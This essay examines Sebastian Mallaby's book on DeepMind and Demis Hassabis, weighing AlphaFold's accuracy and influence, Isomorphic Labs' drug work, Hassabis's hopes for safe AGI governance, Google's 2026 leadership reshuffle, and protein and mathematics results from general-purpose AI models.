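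*Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (TBPN Digest, 2026) also describes Mallaby's account of DeepMind's "strike teams", a management method that Hassabis took from video-game development. Managers move researchers onto shared code and direct them towards one defined result. This suited both AlphaGo, which had a match to win, and AlphaFold, which had a contest with a numerical score. But AlphaFold began in a hackathon, and nobody at the top had assigned the problem, so the method explains how DeepMind finished the work better than it explains how DeepMind chose it.

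### How complete and accurate the predictions are

Reviewing *The Infinity Machine* for Popular Science Books, Brian Clegg faulted Mallaby for making the predictions sound perfect. He also considers them usually too inaccurate for direct practical use. His first point is fair, but others have made similar claims. Scientific American titled an article *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, and Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaFold* that the program "solved the protein structure prediction problem".

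*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, a 2021 DeepMind study by Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, provided predictions for 98.5% of human proteins. But only 58% of the amino acids in those proteins had a confidence score above 70, and 36% scored above 90. Fewer than half of the proteins had a confident prediction for at least three quarters of their length.

The reader's essay cites Mallaby for the statement that crystallography had not mapped 83% of human proteins. The figure seems to come from the same study, but there it is the share of amino acids in human proteins that experiments had not covered. At least a partial structure was known for 35% of the proteins. The mistake may be the essayist's rather than Mallaby's.

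A low confidence score can mean that part of a protein has no fixed shape for AlphaFold to predict. An earlier study estimated that such regions contain between 37% and 50% of the amino acids in human proteins. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that low scores identify these regions about as well as specialised programs do. The regions may therefore account for much of the gap in coverage, though a user who ignores the scores will see a definite shape in the picture where none exists.

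High confidence is no guarantee either. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with crystallographic results and found these errors in the backbone:

| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Share with an error over 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
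| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

Experimental structures of the same protein also differ, because a protein can pack into different crystals in slightly different ways. Terwilliger and colleagues found a median difference of 0.3 ångströms between two crystal structures of the same protein. AlphaFold's most confident predictions were typically off by twice as much. Among side chains with confidence scores above 70, 20% differed from the published structure and at least 7% clearly contradicted the experimental data. For pairs of crystal structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold's predictions were no more reliable for the amino acids that researchers had singled out as important than for the rest, which matters to anyone designing a drug to fit a particular pocket.

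Many proteins change shape when they bind another molecule or when conditions in the cell change, and AlphaFold 2 takes little account of this. Its training favours whichever structure is most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, so it may return only one shape of a protein that switches between two. It is also much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and for parts of proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

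Clegg's second point goes too far, because a prediction can be wrong in some details and still be directly useful. X-ray crystallography, for example, records only part of the information needed to reconstruct a structure, and researchers can often recover the rest if they start from a good enough guess. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions have worked as that guess even where every model based on known structures had failed. Terwilliger and colleagues call the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and recommend experiments to confirm the details, which is a better summary than Clegg's or the headlines'.

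### Effects on research and the search for drugs

By October 2024 more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2. Fortune (2025) reports a study that linked it directly or indirectly to some 200,000 research publications, and more than 400 successful patent applications mentioned it, according to Google DeepMind's data. These numbers measure how widely scientists use the program, but not how much of their work would have happened without it. Individual discoveries show its value more clearly. For example, researchers used AlphaFold to help find a previously unknown group of proteins that sperm need to fertilise an egg. Jumper says he is most gratified by cases like this, where scientists did not know what to look for.

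Paul Adams, a structural biologist who worked on the comparison with crystal data, says in Fudan University's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* that AlphaFold "changed everything and nothing". DeepMind has since disbanded the AlphaFold team after eight years. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* explains that the program had largely done what DeepMind built it to do and outside researchers were already continuing the work.

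AlphaFold has had less effect on medicine so far. Jumper points out that a drug costs roughly $1 billion to develop, so saving $100,000 on a protein structure makes little difference. Clinical trials account for most of the cost, and more than 90% of them fail. Better predictions will make drug development much cheaper only if they help researchers choose drugs that succeed in people.

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs within Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021 to pursue that goal, and he still runs it. With Google DeepMind, it developed AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs said its newer drug design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins and small molecules fit together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug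 design as first trials approach* (2026) reports that the newer system also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, and puts the company's total funding at $7.7 billion.

The latest $5 billion of that came in November 2026. In the announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results (from before any tests in people) for its own cancer and immunology programmes and for work with partners. Two days later Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a research collaboration with MSD, the trade name of the American drug company Merck & Co. Isomorphic's drug candidates had not yet reached clinical trials. AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as Isomorphic's target for its first trials, a year later than it first planned.

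## Science before products, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI released its first GPT language model in 2018, the year the first AlphaFold won its contest. Both laboratories wanted to build AGI, but over the next four years DeepMind became known for a scientific breakthrough and OpenAI for a chatbot. Mallaby explains the difference partly by motive. In *The Modern Oppenheimer + Mailbag Contest Winners*, an episode of the podcast he hosts with Rebecca Patterson, he says that Sam Altman wants power and Mark Zuckerberg wants an advantage for Meta's products, while Hassabis is driven most by science. Hassabis once told Mallaby that Isaac Newton was a failure, meaning that even Newton had not fully understood reality. Hassabis thought he would have to build a superintelligent machine before he could get further.

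Hassabis expects such a machine to work because he thinks nature has patterns it can learn. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he argues that most things in nature, including cells, mountains and planetary orbits, have a stable structure that has survived over time. Such structures should follow patterns that a neural network may be able to learn. AlphaFold is his main evidence, but other fields may have no archive of examples like the one it learned from.

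### The hope for one careful laboratory

Hassabis also thought his approach would be safer. He hoped that a single laboratory, with the best researchers on one team, would build AGI on behalf of everyone, an idea known in the field as the singleton scenario. *Book review* quotes Mallaby's description of "a band of elite scientists in a secluded research center". A laboratory that stops to test while others are racing falls behind, but Mallaby says in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* that one without competitors could test a system 25 times before releasing it.

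Hassabis has also long called for an equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that this would be an international body that sets AI policy. At the real CERN, countries share the cost of experiments, which is closer to the singleton. A shared laboratory could replace the competing companies, whereas a regulator would leave them competing under common rules. Mallaby himself proposes a regulator. He would ban the release of powerful models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall them, and have an agency test new models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. He would also push companies to set aside perhaps 20% of the cost of a large training run for safety research.

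Hassabis tried to write some of this caution into the sale to Google. Google agreed to an independent safety board, which met once, in 2015, chaired by Elon Musk, who was helping to set up OpenAI as a competitor. Hassabis then spent three years in secret negotiations, called Project Mario, over how to govern AI inside a profit-making company. Mallaby, who obtained leaked documents from the negotiations, told Mounk that the talks failed because Google would not give outsiders a say over its technology. The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know* observes that the book records the failure of every such experiment, including OpenAI's non-profit board.

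Mallaby endorses Hassabis's intentions much more than his strategy. He calls the book a "morality tale" about a good man who cannot make AI safe, and says he became more pessimistic while writing it. He would probably prefer machines that write their own successors to arrive in ten years instead of three or four, to give society longer to adjust. But he told Faster, Please! that the singleton idea now looks "crazy". It seemed plausible in 2010 because AI did not work, and everyone who believed in it could fit into one conference in San Francisco. He says rivals were bound to appear once AI started to work, which would mean that DeepMind's scientific success helped to defeat its own plan for safety.

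The LessWrong reviewer doubts that the race was inevitable. Rival countries have agreed on limits to nuclear weapons, and much of the book's evidence suggests that Musk and Altman started the race for reasons unrelated to China. The reviewer adds that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. The rumour could explain why the race began in 2022, but it is harder to believe that the race would never have begun without it.

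On the day his book was published in the United States, Mallaby described Hassabis's view of himself in an interview with the technology talk show TBPN. According to TBPN Digest's summary, Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an AI inventor and failing as an AI steward. This account passed through Mallaby and an editor, so it may not be exactly what Hassabis said, but his public remarks are similar in spirit. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he says that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. Ahmed's *Forget the chatbot wars* (2026) describes a London event for the book where he spoke of a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered far more than the commercial contest. He did not concede defeat, and said he was going to try.

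Events after the TBPN interview made the word "failing" look more apt. Google accepted a ban on weapons uses when it bought DeepMind, and Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has since given ground on it. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider.

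### Why DeepMind was late to language models

DeepMind's preference for science only partly explains why it fell behind OpenAI. Hassabis also had a theory of intelligence that made language models look like a dead end. An extract from *The Infinity Machine* quotes DeepMind's business plan, which listed "language is intelligence expressed" among the field's "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses". Hassabis thought a machine would have to act in the world, or in a simulation of it, to understand what words referred to. A 1990s program might store the sentence "A dog has legs", but nothing in it connected the word "legs" with the legs in a picture. Researchers call this the grounding problem. Hassabis decided that a reader of all of Wikipedia would know quite a lot, but probably not what it feels like to lift a glass.

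Hassabis therefore thought little of OpenAI's first two GPT models, released in 2018 and 2019. Mallaby told UX Magazine that GPT-3 changed Hassabis's mind in 2020 because its answers no longer looked like regurgitated text. Hassabis now says he misjudged two things. First, language is better grounded than he had assumed, because the people who write it and those who give feedback on a model's answers have bodies and live in the physical world.

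Hassabis also concludes that he overestimated how varied people are, and Mallaby broadly accepts the point. Hassabis would once have guessed that describing all possible human behaviour would take something like 10^50 bits of information, but training on the internet's roughly 14 trillion words (a little over 10^13) seems to capture most of it.

The success of language models may show that human behaviour is more regular than Hassabis expected, but it does not show that there is less of it. A modest sample can be enough to learn from when the examples share patterns. AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict strong players' moves from a tiny fraction of the possible positions, and that does not make Go a small game.

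DeepMind's snobbery about engineering may have added to the delay. *Book review* quotes a passage in which Hassabis and his colleagues disparage OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence", while Ilya Sutskever loved OpenAI for revering engineers. The reviewer thinks that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve by getting bigger. Hassabis has since moved closer to Sutskever's view, calling AI "an engineering science" in a June interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

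Still, two years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so Hassabis's early doubts account for only part of the lost time. Google had working chatbots in 2022 but didn't release them, fearing that their invented answers would damage its reputation for reliable information. Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that the public was far more tolerant of them than Google had assumed. Google was protecting an established product, and might have made the same choice if DeepMind had never worked on proteins.

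### The merger and the "third way"

ChatGPT's success ended Hassabis's freedom to choose his projects. In Faster, Please!'s *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby, author of 'The Infinity Machine'*, Mallaby says that Hassabis could define DeepMind's next project before 2022 because he was clearly the leader. Hassabis chose protein folding, which Mallaby calls "AI with a smiley face painted on it". After ChatGPT, everyone had to build a chatbot. Pichai declared a "code red" and told DeepMind to develop a large language model. Hassabis told Mallaby five months after ChatGPT came out that it was "wartime".

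In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI laboratory in Mountain View, California. The two had been competitors and were eight time zones apart, and Mallaby thinks a business school professor would have expected the merger to fail. But in late 2025 the merged lab's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on public leaderboards, and OpenAI declared its own code red.

Mallaby presents this as an answer to the innovator's dilemma, in which a successful company struggles to adopt a technology that threatens its existing business. Hassabis said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will." Mallaby described a "third way" to unSILOed Podcast, in which the company keeps a separate laboratory in reserve and brings it in to fight back fast when a competitor adopts the new technology. DeepMind also brought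 its strike teams and imposed a top-down method on Google Brain's researchers, who had largely set their own direction. Mallaby credits that method for Gemini 3.

The third way describes the outcome better than it describes any plan. Hassabis spent years trying to loosen Google's hold on DeepMind, which doesn't fit the idea of DeepMind as a reserve force, and he at first dismissed the technology that Google later needed him to build. Strike teams were also only one of several changes. Google pooled the staff of two large laboratories, and Pichai committed tens of billions of dollars to computing, so nobody can say how Gemini would have fared with that money but without the strike teams.

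A review in the engineering magazine *IEEE Micro* criticises the book for saying little about how discoveries become products, and raises the question of why AlphaGo succeeded where IBM's Watson, a program that won a television quiz in 2011, did not. Mallaby comes nearest to an answer with the third way, but that concerns how Google organised its staff. AlphaGo never became a product either. Its main commercial legacy is reinforcement learning, which other companies could also use. The review also faults Mallaby for neglecting public funding of science. That omission matters most for AlphaFold, because public money paid for much of the laboratory work that produced its training data.

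### Delays, departures and the August reshuffle

Google's lead did not last. In May 2026 it unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it the following month, but it missed that date and another in July. By August, its strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Jumper left for Anthropic in June, the same week that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic.

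Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a reorganisation in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* on 5 August. Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and kept his role at Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Pichai. Axios's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes a memo in which Hassabis says he wants "time and space to focus on the big picture".

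Nolan spoke to three current employees and one former one, and put their complaints to Google.

| Subject | Employees | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Google neglected coding while it protected search and competed on chat | The model was in testing, and teams were working to improve coding |
| Departures | Rivals poached staff, who were frustrated at being behind and wanted shares in companies about to go public | People regularly move between technology companies |
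| Hassabis | The Gemini team rarely saw him | He was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View |
| Control | Power was moving from London to California | DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and Google remained committed to London |

Four anonymous employees cannot speak for the whole laboratory, and a company spokesperson has an incentive to play down a crisis. But the new structure is some evidence for what the employees said about control. Google did not appoint another chief executive of DeepMind, so the person now running it has less formal independence than Hassabis had.

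Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, that nobody forced him out. They say he had been handing responsibility for Gemini to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Albergotti, who interviewed Hassabis in June, found him uninterested in discussing Google's successful products. Their account is compatible with the employees', since Hassabis may have wanted to leave the job while Pichai wanted tighter control of it.

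Albergotti's timeline is awkward for Mallaby because it has Hassabis already withdrawing from Gemini some months before Gemini 3, which Mallaby cites as evidence of Hassabis's "zeal for leading a product organization". Hassabis had also told Mallaby several times that building Gemini no longer distracted him from research on AGI. But Mallaby did notice that Hassabis was also drawn to a life away from products. Hassabis often talked of retiring to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Einstein worked, and Mallaby told TBPN that Hassabis himself might not know which life he would choose.

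The delays also show how much strike teams depend on choosing the right goal. One engineer told Nolan that Google had focused on chat and search in the summer of 2025 while its rivals moved ahead on coding and agents. Google was months behind by the time it noticed.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the day of the reshuffle to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation in which Google will invest. He indicated to *The New York Times* that he would have more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries outside a public company. Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google partly to gain that freedom.

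In April, before most of this happened, Knowles suggested in *The Spectator* that DeepMind may have peaked with AlphaFold, "at least for now". If he meant products, Gemini 3 was already evidence against him, though events over the summer made his suggestion more plausible. In October, Google released Gemini 4, which returned it to the group of companies with the strongest public models. The reshuffle can have contributed little to that recovery, because Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before Hassabis stepped down.

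Mallaby's interviews since August have returned to regulation and the history of the AI race. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), from September, he calls for urgent regulation and explains why Europe will have to follow the United States. He had earlier told Mounk that Europe, and perhaps Britain in particular, could open talks with China without waiting for Washington. Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), from November, covers DeepMind's founding, its breakthroughs and how the field reached its present state.

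### Science from general-purpose models

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict protein structures and do little else, while OpenAI's GPT-3 could write about proteins but not work out their shapes. General-purpose models can now do some protein science too. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to five different targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). Specialised biology models helped to supply the amino acid sequences and choose the candidates, so the general model did not replace the kind of tool that DeepMind pioneered, but it took over part of the scientist's job of deciding how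 to use one.

A recent result in mathematics relied on less specialised help. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check. The result implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, so DeepMind's old jibe about brute force without intelligence does not fit it.

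These results weaken the case for keeping science apart from products. A company can now build a general model, earn money from it and use the same methods for research. Hassabis had already accepted much of this when he told Mallaby that developing Gemini was scientific progress. The Critic goes further and treats AlphaGo and AlphaFold as "eye-catching showcase demonstrations". It adds that AlphaFold has discovered no proteins, but that is the wrong test because AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins.

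Companies still have to choose how to use their computing power. Albergotti reports that coding uses most of the industry's computing power, and Google's employees blame the company's troubles on giving coding too little attention. DeepMind spent years on protein folding and then gave the predictions away. A laboratory that did the same in 2026 would be using its staff and computers for science while its competitors used theirs for products.
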